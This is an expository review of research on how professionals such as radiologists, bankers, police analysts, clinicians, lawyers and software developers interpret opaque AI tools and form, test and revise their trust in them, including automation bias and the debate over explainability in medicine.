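Dr. D and a colleague, Dr. A, tried to work out which bones the bone-age tool relied on. Dr. D thought they might disagree with it if it used the wrist, because she gives more weight to the bones near the fingertips. Dr. A asked whether it used the wrist, and neither of them knew.

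A saliency map might have helped these radiologists. It shows only where a model found something important, but that was what they wanted to know. Lebovitz and colleagues learned from published research that the algorithm behind the tool could produce such maps, but Urbanside's version didn't include them. If a map had highlighted the wrist, Dr. D would have had a professional reason to discount the result.

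She might still not have made better estimates, since experiments with saliency maps give little reason to expect a large improvement, and a map of the fingertips could have made her too trusting. But the model could have supplied the information, so this part of the opacity came from how someone had set up the tool.

### Other explanations for the difference

Three departments are too few to show which factor mattered. They differed in their tools, tasks, evidence and workload, and any of these could explain why the lung radiologists behaved differently. Lebovitz and colleagues present the three factors as suggestions for future research. A stronger test would keep the tool and task the same and change only one factor, for example by giving half the breast radiologists twice as long per patient.

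The breast tool may also have been less useful. Published research reported that it found cancers about as well as radiologists, but nobody in the study could measure how often its extra marks at Urbanside were right. If nearly all of them were scars and harmless calcium deposits, dismissing them at a glance was a sensible use of three minutes. The department may have had the tool for financial reasons. Since 2003, the US government has required insurers to pay for such tools in breast screening, which led many centres to buy them.

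It's also unclear whether interrogation improved the diagnoses. *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues, 2025) says that it led to more accurate treatment, but Lebovitz and colleagues recorded only what the radiologists decided and how certain they felt, and did not follow the patients. Dr. T's two additions may have been real nodules or harmless vessels. Perhaps any prompt to look again would have helped him. Researchers could test this on old scans with known outcomes by comparing the tool's marks with the same number of marks placed at random.

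A leader of AI research at Urbanside thought that explanations were unnecessary as long as a tool performed well. The researchers disagree, because the lung radiologists spent scarce time checking the findings of a tool with good published results. They also warn against treating interrogation as a substitute for interpretable tools, and urge designers to keep working on such tools. Professionals who can't examine a tool's reasoning also lose a chance to learn from it.

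### Black boxing in an investment bank

The radiologists wanted reasons and couldn't get them, but in other workplaces people stop asking for them. *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (Anthony, 2021) reports on two years of fieldwork with four groups in an investment bank, where bankers used software to structure and process financial data. Anthony says the bankers black boxed this software when they trusted it without understanding how it worked.

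All four groups checked their analyses, but they divided the work in two ways, which Anthony calls partitioning and co-construction. In partitioning, junior bankers assembled the data and ran the software, and only senior bankers interpreted the results. In co-construction, junior bankers also interpreted the results, and senior bankers gave them feedback on their reasoning and choices.

Junior and senior bankers in the partitioned groups took the algorithms for granted, while those in the co-constructing groups were aware of them and understood how they could affect an analysis. So bankers could check a result without understanding the calculation behind it.

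An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the software values a company with this formula:

value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − long-term growth rate)

With a cash flow of $12 million, a discount rate of 8% and growth of 2%, a company is worth 12 ÷ (0.08 − 0.02) = $200 million. If the software uses 3% growth instead, the value rises to 12 ÷ (0.08 − 0.03) = $240 million. In a partitioned group, the junior banker enters the cash flow and passes on the result. The senior banker compares $240 million with the prices of similar companies and finds it reasonable. This is a real check, but neither banker has asked where the 3% came from. The junior banker assumes the senior one would notice a problem, and the senior banker assumes the junior one knows how the software works. If the junior banker had to defend the valuation, the senior one would probably ask about the growth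 rate, and the junior banker would have to find out where it came from.

The bankers had fewer ways to check their results than the radiologists did. *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work* (Anthony, 2018), an earlier account of the same fieldwork, describes them as working without the theoretical or physical mechanisms that help other professions validate results. An engineer can test a beam and a radiologist can return to the scan, but a banker can't inspect the true value of a company, so hidden assumptions matter more.

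Anthony found that black boxing also affected the bankers' careers, changed the analyses they produced, and limited how much expertise the junior ones developed. This could perpetuate the problem, because junior bankers who never learn how the software works may later become the senior bankers who interpret its results.

This is some of the best evidence that opacity can come from how people divide their work. Bankers elsewhere in the same bank understood the algorithms in their tools, so complexity alone probably doesn't explain why the partitioned groups didn't. But Anthony observed existing groups and did not assign how they worked, so the understanding may partly cause the sharing. Bankers who understand their software may be more willing to discuss it with junior staff.

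The software also may not have been a learned model. A banker can look up a growth rate or follow a formula, but nobody can read a large neural network in the same way. Co-construction might still lead people to ask what data such a network learned from and how well it had performed on similar companies, but it would not let them trace how the network reached an individual result.

### Police officers who translated predictions

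Some organisations appoint go-betweens to understand a tool on behalf of everyone else. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) describes how this worked out at a police station in a large Dutch city. The study ran from October 2016 to April 2019 and included 565 hours of observation.

The Dutch police built a tool called the Crime Anticipation System, which predicts where and when crimes such as burglary are most likely. It divides a map of the country into small squares and colours those with a high predicted risk. The model is a logistic regression, the same simple type as some of the child-welfare scores. It uses 47 variables, including average house prices and the time since the last burglary. According to Waardenburg, even the data scientists could not follow its individual predictions in practice, because it used so much data, made so many predictions and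 updated itself automatically.

The managers who decided where to send patrols hardly looked at the map. They left that to about 15 intelligence officers, who had previously searched police databases for colleagues. The data scientists expected these officers to work out why the map predicted a burglary, for instance because the houses had poor locks, but did not think the officers needed to understand the model. The data scientists worked in a different building and met the officers about twice a year.

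At first, the intelligence officers simply passed on the predictions. To make the weekly list, an officer had to select a time slot from a menu 168 times and type the results into a document. The officers assumed that the managers would know what the predictions were based on. The managers found the lists too long and too vague, and tended to ignore them.

The officers then tried to interpret the predictions. They asked the data scientists how the model worked and received a link to the full list of variables. The list didn't show which variables had turned a particular square red. One officer, Wendy, said that even the top three would be useful. The officers had more success learning what the managers needed. They asked local police about door locks, street lighting and parking, and sometimes added a suspect's name and photograph to a prediction. Managers began to act on their suggestions.

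Eventually the officers replaced many of the predictions with their own. They used another tool, whose results they could explain, to search for patterns in crime reports. Wendy said that the officers no longer referred to the Crime Anticipation System, and that managers nearly always followed their recommendations.

Software could probably have given Wendy her top three, although the officers treated their lack of insight into the model as insurmountable. Because a logistic regression uses a weighted sum, a program can rank the variables by how far each moved a square's score above or below the average, much as one of the Colorado displays did for child-welfare screeners. The ranking would not have explained why burglars chose a street, which the data scientists wanted the officers to find out. But an officer could have seen whether a prediction was based on last week's burglaries or on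 house prices, and known what to check. The way the police divided the work seems to have kept this information from the officers at least as much as the mathematics did.

The managers could ask an officer why she recommended a patrol and get an answer, which they could not get from a red square. But their trust in the officers does not show that the officers' recommendations were more accurate than the model's. If the model had found a pattern that no officer would have noticed, the managers might never have heard of it.

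Professionals also have reasons to limit their use of an algorithm that have little to do with understanding it. In 2017, the sociologist Angèle Christin compared web newsrooms with criminal courts and found that people in both limited the influence of algorithms on their work by dragging their feet, gaming the numbers or openly criticising the tools. Researchers therefore can't assume that staff who ignore a tool would use it if someone explained it to them.

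### Explaining a model while building it

The Dutch data scientists finished their model before the intelligence officers had to make sense of it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied three projects in which developers and professional users talked much earlier. An Australian state tax office wanted to predict who would fail to pay land tax, and an Australian health department wanted to detect sepsis in emergency waiting rooms. A large US company wanted to check whether the safety policies of about 80,000 new contractors a year met its standards.

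In the early stages, most of the explaining was between people. A team leader at the tax office told the data scientists what happened at each step of collecting a debt, from the first notice to legal action. The data scientists explained to staff that a 90% risk of default was not a certainty, and that nobody should send letters based on it without a human check. Once the tools were in use or in testing, on-screen explanations became more important. For example, the contractor tool highlighted the passages in a policy that led to its assessment, so that a safety specialist could read them and overrule it.

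Some of these exchanges changed what the professionals believed about their own work. Tax staff learned that many people who had previously had an interest-free payment plan failed to pay later because they thought the plan was still running. They also realised that some taxpayers under 35 had moved house and were not ignoring their letters. The office switched to email for this group, and more of them paid on time. At the US company, a compliance manager who had written the criteria for judging contractors' documents disputed some of the tool's assessments. The manager then reread the documents and found that the mistakes were the manager's own.

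The developers also learned that they had misunderstood the work. The sepsis team had designed its tool assuming that nurses regularly walked round the waiting room to check on patients, as the official procedure required, but the nurses were too busy to do so. Studying the model's internals would not have revealed this mistake.

These conversations can also lead people to trust an explanation too much. The tax office combined the outputs of a neural network and a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. The data scientist found the network hard to explain, so the team showed staff which inputs had most affected the forest's output. But those inputs explain only part of the combined result. If the network rated a taxpayer as high-risk and the forest did not, the inputs shown to staff could be a poor guide to the final score.

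The evidence comes from 15 interviews with 11 people, most of whom had built, designed or managed the systems and none of whom was a triage nurse. A tool's developers are likely to think their explanations worked, and they may have learned the most from the conversations. A nurse who joins the hospital a year later gets a coloured flag and a list of factors, but she can't ask the data scientists what they were told about waiting rooms unless the hospital keeps someone available to answer.

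### Opacity between colleagues

Generative AI has made it harder for professionals to tell what their colleagues have done. When a senior lawyer receives a memo from a junior one, she may not know whether he read the judgments it cites or has doubts about its conclusion. This problem is separate from the opacity of the tool, since understanding every step the language model took wouldn't tell her what he had done. The model might also remain opaque to both of them even if he told her exactly how he had used it.

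Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026), in *The Fabricated Front*, analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work, which Anthropic had collected using its own AI model as the interviewer. The participants were 125 scientists, 125 people in creative jobs and 1,000 people from the general workforce. The researchers distinguished five things that AI can hide from colleagues:

| What colleagues can't tell | Researchers' term | Share of interviews |
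|---|---|---|
| Whether the words express the sender's own attitude | Voice | 61.8% |
| Whether the person can account for the work | Provenance | 45.1% |
| How much effort the work took | Investment | 38.1% |
| Whether the person is unsure | Vulnerability | 30.4% |
| Whether the person was paying attention | Attention | 9.4% |

These shares include interviews in which people merely described a task where the problem could arise. Participants explicitly named the problem in only 29% of the voice cases (about 18% of all interviews) and 11% of the hidden uncertainty cases (about 3% of all interviews).

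People made more effort to avoid some kinds of opacity than others. They tried to avoid opacity about voice and provenance in 344 recorded cases and created or allowed it in 464. For opacity about effort, uncertainty and attention, the figures were 50 and 822. One scientist always checked the model's references, because it supplied nonexistent quotations about half the time and the reviewers would know the subject. But few people worried that they were hiding how little they had done or how unsure they were.

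Hidden uncertainty may be the most serious form of opacity for professional decisions. A medical student said they asked a medical AI tool questions they were "too nervous to ask in real life", and sometimes used it to check their assessment before presenting it to the senior doctor. The student may well present a better assessment as a result, but the senior doctor no longer hears the questions that would have shown her what the student doesn't understand. In Anthony's co-constructing groups, feedback on junior bankers' reasoning helped keep the software from becoming a black box. If a chatbot supplies the reasoning, the senior banker may correct an argument that the junior banker never made and doesn't fully follow.

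Hidden inattention can also damage the records people rely on. A project lead at a software company said that colleagues participated less in meetings, or skipped them, because an AI tool would write the notes. The tool sometimes left out who had agreed to do a task, or listed tasks that nobody had assigned, and fewer people were paying enough attention to notice these mistakes.

The interviews give only a rough picture of how common this is. The researchers recruited no one themselves and observed no one at work. People may also admit things to an AI interviewer that they would not tell a colleague, or the reverse. Another language model, GPT-5.4, classified most of the answers. Two people who checked 50 interviews mostly agreed with its classifications, but their agreement on provenance was poor, so the 45.1% figure is especially uncertain.

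Van Nuenen and colleagues doubt that a general duty to disclose AI use would help much. People already disclose selectively. One software developer shared AI methods freely with other developers but didn't tell the employer that a piece of work had taken only 16 minutes, and had the rest of the day off. The researchers recommend that organisations specify which kinds of human involvement must remain open to inspection, and by whom. A law firm could require whoever signs a memo to have read every judgment it cites. A senior lawyer would still need time to question a junior colleague to find out whether he understood the judgments.

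## How professionals form and revise their trust

Professionals decide how far to trust an AI tool much as a senior lawyer decides how far to trust a junior colleague, by asking where he trained, reading his work, listening to what others say about him and seeing how his cases turn out. They usually do this without knowing how the tool reaches its results. Lee and See argue that trust matters most when a system is too complex to understand fully and no fixed procedure covers the situation.

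Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust in a machine. Performance is what the machine does and has done. Process is how it works, and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it. A radiologist may know that her tool found most of the cancers in a trial (performance) and that the supplier designed it to catch small nodules that people overlook (purpose). If the tool is opaque, she knows little about its process, and may infer from the good record that the method is sound. They note that trust tends to be more fragile when it rests on only one of the three.

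Trust and use also affect each other. Someone who distrusts a tool may stop using it, and then can't see whether it works. Someone who trusts it may check it less often and miss its faults, so her trust keeps growing. This effect is stronger for some tools than for others. An operator can see how well an automatic controller runs a pump only by letting it run the pump, but a radiologist can look at a tool's marks on a scan without acting on them. She could therefore learn about the tool without putting a patient at risk, if she finds out which marks were right.

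### Reputation and institutional approval

Most professionals hear about a tool before they use it. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals at eight institutions. Participants' trust depended on transparency, testing on local patients, their institution's endorsement and clear rules about who would be responsible for a mistake. Participants did not need to have used an AI tool, so some of these may be conditions that people set before using one and would not insist on at work.

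It makes sense for a nurse to rely on her hospital's approval of a tool if the hospital has tested it, because the hospital can examine thousands of cases while she sees only her own. But approval doesn't always mean the tool has been tested, since some US hospitals in the national survey didn't know whether anyone had tested their models.

A bad reputation can also spread through training. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 UK clinicians about software that suggests a diagnosis from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Most distrusted it, and one called it "wildly inaccurate". Several had been taught to ignore it, one of them in medical school. This advice protects junior doctors from bad suggestions, but a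 doctor who follows it won't notice if a later version improves.

The same clinicians were optimistic about future AI, which they seemed to regard as a different kind of technology. Most said they would not need to know how it reached a result as long as it was highly accurate. Their distrust of the current software came at least partly from using it, but they had no such experience with future AI.

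### First encounters

The Danish psychologists whom Kelly and colleagues interviewed went through three stages when they first tried a model that suggests treatments. They worked out what it was showing them, considered what could go wrong, and then decided to rely on it under certain conditions. For example, they would accept it for screening patients before an interview if the clinic had safeguards such as flagging suicide risk. They also wanted to keep receiving evaluation results after the model came into use.

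People often start by looking for familiar information. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026), 16 HIV clinicians in South Carolina saw a mock-up of a tool that predicts whether treatment will stop suppressing the virus. Many looked first for the amount of virus in the blood and the CD4 immune cell count, which they already used to judge how a patient was doing. One clinician wanted to use the tool alongside normal practice for a while before depending on it. The mock-up showed fixed risk levels for three patients, so the clinicians could not learn from it how often a real tool would be right.

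Wu and colleagues conclude that clinicians mainly want explanations when a prediction differs from their own. This is plausible and fits what the lung radiologists at Urbanside did, but the support comes from one clinician, who would not click for an explanation if the prediction matched. Others wanted explanations so they could act on them. One said that if a lack of transport accounted for half of a patient's risk, that was the problem to fix first. This clinician would want the explanation even when the prediction was no surprise.

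The trust clinicians report also depends on how sick the patient is. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians in Atlanta, most of them in emergency or intensive care. For a stable patient, 75% said they would trust an AI recommendation, compared with 47% for a deteriorating patient and 44% for a critically ill one. This caution may be sensible even if the tool is equally accurate for all three, because a mistake does more harm to a sicker patient.

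In the same survey, 79% said understanding an AI output increased their trust, and 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. The first figure is consistent with what the ECG clinicians said, since an explanation can increase trust without being necessary for it. But only 39% of respondents had used AI in clinical practice, so most were predicting their own reactions.

### Checking against one's own judgment

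Once a professional starts using a tool, she can count how often it agrees with her, but this is a poor measure of its accuracy. Suppose she is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, the tool is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.9 = 72%) and when both are wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 2%), for a total of 74%. If she blames the tool for every disagreement, she will think it is right 74% of the time, which is less often than she is. If the tool instead made exactly the same mistakes as she does, it would be right only 80% of the time, but she would think it was perfect.

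A professional can learn more by looking into the reasons for a disagreement with the system. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*. AICare charts a patient's risk over time, lists the factors behind it and adds a recommendation from a language model. One doctor, who usually focused on albumin and potassium, saw that the system gave weight to sodium and a hormone instead. She said that this "opened up my thinking" and that she would look into the research. Another objected that the language model's text had warned of digestive disease when the patient's value for it was zero. In her view, doctors can't trust a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense.

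Senior clinicians seemed to check the system differently from junior ones. Zhu and colleagues had usable screen recordings of nine seniors, with more than five years' experience, and three juniors. The seniors hovered over points on the risk chart more than three times as often and moved between past and current data about four times as often. The researchers interpret this as seniors challenging the AI's logic and juniors using its summary to organise their own analysis. This conclusion is tentative because there were only three juniors. Frequent cursor movement may also mean that someone is struggling to read the chart, which several participants called messy or overwhelming.

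AICare raised the clinicians' average confidence from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5% among the eight clinicians for whom the researchers could compare it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The three juniors in that group were less accurate with the system than without it (60% against 73%), though three people are too few to show much.

### Colleagues' accounts and visible errors

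A colleague's experience can change how someone responds to a tool she has barely used. False alarms usually make people slower to respond to warning systems. Lee and See cite an experiment in which gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect, so listeners trusted the system more on the basis of false information.

Chance alone can lead honest colleagues to give very different accounts of the same tool. If the tool is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, then over 20 cases a user has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of seeing no errors, a 38% chance of seeing exactly one and a 26% chance of seeing two or more. One radiologist could therefore call the tool flawless, a second could call it good and a third could call it unreliable.

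If a tool is right 95% of the time, a user needs 59 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If it is right 99% of the time, she needs 299. A short run without errors doesn't prove much, since a tool that is right only 86% of the time will still get 20 cases in a row right about 5% of the time.

Errors tend to cluster. If a tool fails mostly on patients with scarred lungs, the radiologist who sees those patients will encounter most of its mistakes, and her colleagues may think she is exaggerating how often it fails.

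Twenty radiologists who each see 20 cases have 400 cases between them, with about 20 errors, which is enough to estimate the error rate quite well. But people tend to talk about failures, so a new colleague may hear 20 stories about mistakes and nothing about the other 380 cases. A shared record would correct this impression only if it included the cases without errors.

### Outcomes learned late, in part or never

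The figure of 59 cases assumes that the user always finds out whether the tool was right. If she finds out in only some cases, chosen at random, she needs many more:

| How often she learns the right answer | Chance that a given case reveals an error | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 5% | 59 |
| Half the time | 2.5% | 119 |
| One time in ten | 0.5% | 598 |

Delayed feedback also makes it harder for professionals to assess a tool. A radiologist who learns the outcome of a case a year later has relied on the tool all that time without being able to judge it, and the supplier may have replaced the model in the meantime.

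Professionals seldom see a random sample of a tool's results at work. A radiologist soon learns which cancer alerts were false, because hospitals biopsy suspicious spots. But if she and the tool both miss a cancer, the tumour may appear two years later at another hospital, so she will see many of the tool's false alarms and few of its misses. Acting on a prediction can also hide whether it was correct. If a nurse responds to a sepsis alert and the patient stays well, the treatment may have worked or the alert may have been false.

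*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much feedback affects which AI assistants persuade people. In the experiment, participants answered 30 difficult reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an assistant. Helpful assistants always argued for the right answer, unhelpful ones always argued for the wrong answer, and a third group argued for the right answer half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%.

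Participants relied heavily on the assistant from the start, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. They were not professionals, however, and the researchers had chosen questions that people got right only about half the time. A lawyer would recognise some bad legal arguments without being told the answer, but on questions outside her field she may be in much the same position as the participants.

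Sometimes nobody can say for certain whether the tool was right. Experts may read a scan differently, and whether a patient counts as having had sepsis depends on the definition. Suppose a tool is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, the expert labels used to check it are right on 90%, and their errors are independent. The tool will disagree with the labels in 14% of cases, made up of 9.5% where the label is wrong and 4.5% where the tool is wrong. About two thirds of the tool's apparent mistakes are really label errors, so a professional who trusts the labels will trust the tool too little. If the tool learned from similar labels, it may repeat the experts' errors and appear more accurate than it is, which can lead the professional to trust it too much.

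### How trust recovers after an error

In the experiments that Lee and See review, many of them in simulated industrial plants, trust fell after a fault and recovered slowly, even after the machine was working properly again. They describe the change as roughly exponential. Suppose an operator's trust drops from 90 to 60 on a 100-point scale, then regains a fifth of the remaining loss each day. It would be at 66 after one day, about 80 after five and about 87 after ten.

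Trust may not recover fully if the operator switches to manual control, because she can no longer see that the machine has improved. The kind of fault also matters. In some of the experiments, a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large but constant one, because operators could learn to work around the constant fault. A radiologist might similarly keep trusting a tool that always mistakes surgical clips for tumours, but stop using one that occasionally marks healthy tissue for no apparent reason.

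*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, mentions some in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw errors, even though the AI was performing as well as expected. Someone who expects a tool to be perfect can react this way to a single error in 20 cases, which is the average rate for a tool that is 95% accurate. Telling users the error rate in advance might prevent this reaction.

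Fewer studies follow professionals at work for long enough to see how their trust stabilizes. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time, although they knew it was imperfect. Their trust depended on the system's transparency and consistency as well as its performance, and on their own values. The paper also cites research on repeated legal decisions, which found that trust depended partly on when errors occurred.

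The same paper notes that such studies examine whether people rely on AI appropriately, but not whether they can still reason well without it. That ability affects trust, because a professional who loses practice becomes worse at recognizing the tool's mistakes. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed people in three waves, suggests that their trust in AI for complex technical tasks may have outgrown their ability to check the results.

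### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which she fails to act because the AI did not prompt her.

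Some of the clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists classified correctly depended heavily on the suggestion:

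| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these cases wrong. The setting may exaggerate the problem, because the tool was right on the first ten mammograms. A tool that is right only 70% of the time would do that about 3% of the time, so the radiologists had good reason to overrate it. But they could still have judged each image for themselves.

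Professionals may also act on advice they say they trust less. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a study in which 59 nurses and nine physicians each assessed 21 invented cases. For each case, they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, rated their trust, and then learned whether the recommendation was correct. On a seven-point scale, they trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than correct ones. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones.

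The participants made the right choice 66% of the time, whereas rejecting every recommendation would have been right 52% of the time, so they were not accepting recommendations blindly. Having some doubts about a recommendation is also compatible with accepting it, especially when the answer must be yes or no. But a hospital that measured only their trust ratings would see that they distinguished good advice from bad, and could miss how much bad advice they followed. The participants came from an online panel that relied on self-reported professions, and no real patient was at stake.

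Feedback was less useful to participants in the study by Choudhury and colleagues than in the one by Jones and colleagues. In the Jones study, the helpful assistant was always right and the unhelpful one always wrong, so participants needed only a few answers to learn what to do with the next piece of advice. In the Choudhury study, the AI was right in 10 cases and wrong in 11. Participants could learn from feedback that it was often wrong, but not whether it was wrong about the next patient. To judge that, they needed medical knowledge or some useful sign in the recommendation itself.

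Having other work to do makes errors harder to catch. Lee and See report that people who only had to monitor a reliable system noticed almost all of its failures, but people with several tasks, including experienced pilots, missed many more. In one flight simulation, taking back manual control for ten minutes helped people detect later failures. Lee and See also mention that checking a reliable system less often can be reasonable, because it leaves more attention for other tasks. A radiologist who double-checked every result from a tool that was right 999 times in 1,000 might miss more cancers elsewhere in her work. Whether missing an occasional error shows bias therefore also depends on how much other work she would have had to neglect to find it.

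### What developers and lawyers check

According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Software developers can verify output fairly easily, because they can run and test code. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, but only 33% trusted the tools' accuracy and 46% distrusted it.

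Developers who distrust AI-written code don't always check it. Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software, surveyed more than 1,100 developers and reported in January 2026 that 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly. Only 48% said they always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's history), and 38% said reviewing it took more effort than reviewing a colleague's code. Sonar benefits from such findings, and the survey relied on self-reports.

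In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the research group METR randomly decided whether 16 experienced developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The tools are now old, so the slowdown may no longer apply. But the developers misjudged the effect of AI even on work they had just finished, which suggests that professionals' experience with a tool can mislead them about how much it helps.

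A lawyer can check a citation by reading the judgment, but checking a memo with 20 citations would take two hours at six minutes each. If each citation has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 is wrong. If exactly one is wrong and she checks five at random to save time, she has only a one-in-four chance of finding it.

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools gave false answers, or cited sources that did not support their claims, between 17% and 33% of the time. Newer versions may do better.

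The evidence about what lawyers check is less direct. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court cases involving material that AI had invented, and by the end of 2025 it contained several hundred. In each case, someone filed a document without checking it properly. The database doesn't show how often practising lawyers skip the check, because many of those people were representing themselves and it can't include errors that lawyers caught before filing or that courts never noticed.

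### Does warranted trust need an explanation?

How people come to trust a tool is a separate question from whether their trust is justified. Writers on medical AI disagree about whether justified trust depends on having an explanation. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

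The philosopher Alex John London argues that accuracy matters more than explainability. Doctors often use treatments whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and they have learned to trust careful trials over plausible theories of why a treatment should work. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain can lead to deaths. In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma reached a similar conclusion by applying computational reliabilism to medical AI. On this view, which Durán and Formanek had developed for simulations, doctors can be justified in believing a black box's results if they have good evidence that it is reliable, such as validation tests and a history of successful use. Durán and Jongsma add that deciding what to do with a reliable result still requires professional judgment and attention to the patient's values.

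Blackman and Veerapen, who mostly side with the reliabilists, add that the best explainable algorithm can't be more accurate than the best algorithm overall, because explainable algorithms are a subset of all possible algorithms. This is true, but it applies to the best algorithms that could exist. A hospital has to choose among those that developers have built, and Rudin's examples suggest that a readable one is sometimes just as good. A more accurate tool also doesn't guarantee more accurate doctors, as the experiments on automation bias show.

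Opponents object that an AI system's good average performance may be little help with a particular patient. Ibrahim and Hudson (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, imagine a 58-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department feeling unwell and slightly confused. An AI system rates her risk of sepsis as low, so she waits, and several hours later she goes into septic shock. The model relied heavily on heart rate, and she was taking beta blockers, which had kept hers down. If the screen had shown "normal heart rate" as the main reason for the low score, a doctor who knew about the beta blockers could have discounted the score.

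Blackman and Veerapen reply to such cases that doctors can compare a patient with the people on whom the developers trained and tested the tool, as they would with a drug trial. That would have worked here if the supplier had reported results for patients on beta blockers. But no supplier can test every combination of drugs and illnesses, and an explanation might reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for. In experiments, however, explanations have seldom helped clinicians catch errors, so it is doubtful that they would often reveal such problems in practice.

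Ibrahim and Hudson also argue from accountability. After serious harm, healthcare providers in England have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to tell the patient what happened. In the imagined case, the staff can report the low score but can't explain why the system gave so little weight to the patient's confusion. Ibrahim and Hudson want high-risk systems to show which clinical features drove a result, explain the reasoning in medical terms, and state how reliable the system is for similar patients. They accept that opacity matters much less for a tool that schedules appointments.

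A reliabilist can answer that the doctor has to justify her own decision, which she can do without explaining the model. She could tell the patient what she observed, how well the tool had performed in tests and why she gave its result the weight she did. Blackman and Veerapen point out that many critics write as if a black box made the decision by itself. The reliabilist's answer works when the doctor has examined the patient, but is weaker when a low score meant that no senior doctor did. The supplier in the example had also refused to disclose how the model weighted its inputs. So part of what the patient could not learn was a trade secret, which the supplier could have revealed without any advance in explaining neural networks.

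The third objection is that conditions change. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that did better than specialists during development but could not grade many of the images from a Thai hospital with poor lighting. A drug that works in one hospital will usually work in the next, but the same is not true of a model. They answer that this is a problem of data and testing, and that an explainable model can fail in a new hospital too.

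An explanation can't replace local tests and continued monitoring. But monitoring a tool depends on finding out what happened to the people it assessed. A hospital that learns within days whether an alert was correct can quickly notice that a tool has got worse. A child-welfare office whose tool predicts events over the next two years may have to wait that long, and an accurate account of what drives the scores might let its staff spot a problem sooner.
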